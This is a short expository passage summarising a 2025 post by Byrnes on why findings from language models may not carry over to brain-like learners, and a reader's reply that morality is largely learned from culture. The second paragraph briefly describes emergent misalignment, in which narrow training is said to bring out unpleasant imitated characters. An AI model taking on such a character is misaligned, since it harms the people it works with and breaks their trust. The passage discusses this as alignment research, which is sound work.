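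In a note to his 2025 post, Byrnes warns against extrapolating from language models to brain-like learners. He argues that strange, futuristic scenarios aren't really new to language models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. This is his reply to an objection he expects from some readers, that the models already make sensible judgements about such scenarios. He also thinks that behaviour and desire are hard to separate in language models but would be clearly distinct in a brain-like learner. He illustrates the distinction with his own desire to visit Paris, where he has never been.

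The same caution applies to bad results. Some researchers think emergent misalignment happens because models learn to imitate unpleasant characters from human text, and narrow training brings those characters out. A learner that didn't get its abilities from imitation might have no such character to bring out.

A reader replied to Byrnes's 2025 post that people learn much of their morality from culture. The reader argued that almost nobody objected to slavery before the eighteenth century, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. Language models already apply moral ideas from their training to unusual cases, and the reader thinks an artificial general intelligence could do much the same. If so, engineers could predict a learner's values partly from what it reads, but those values might also change as much as human culture has.
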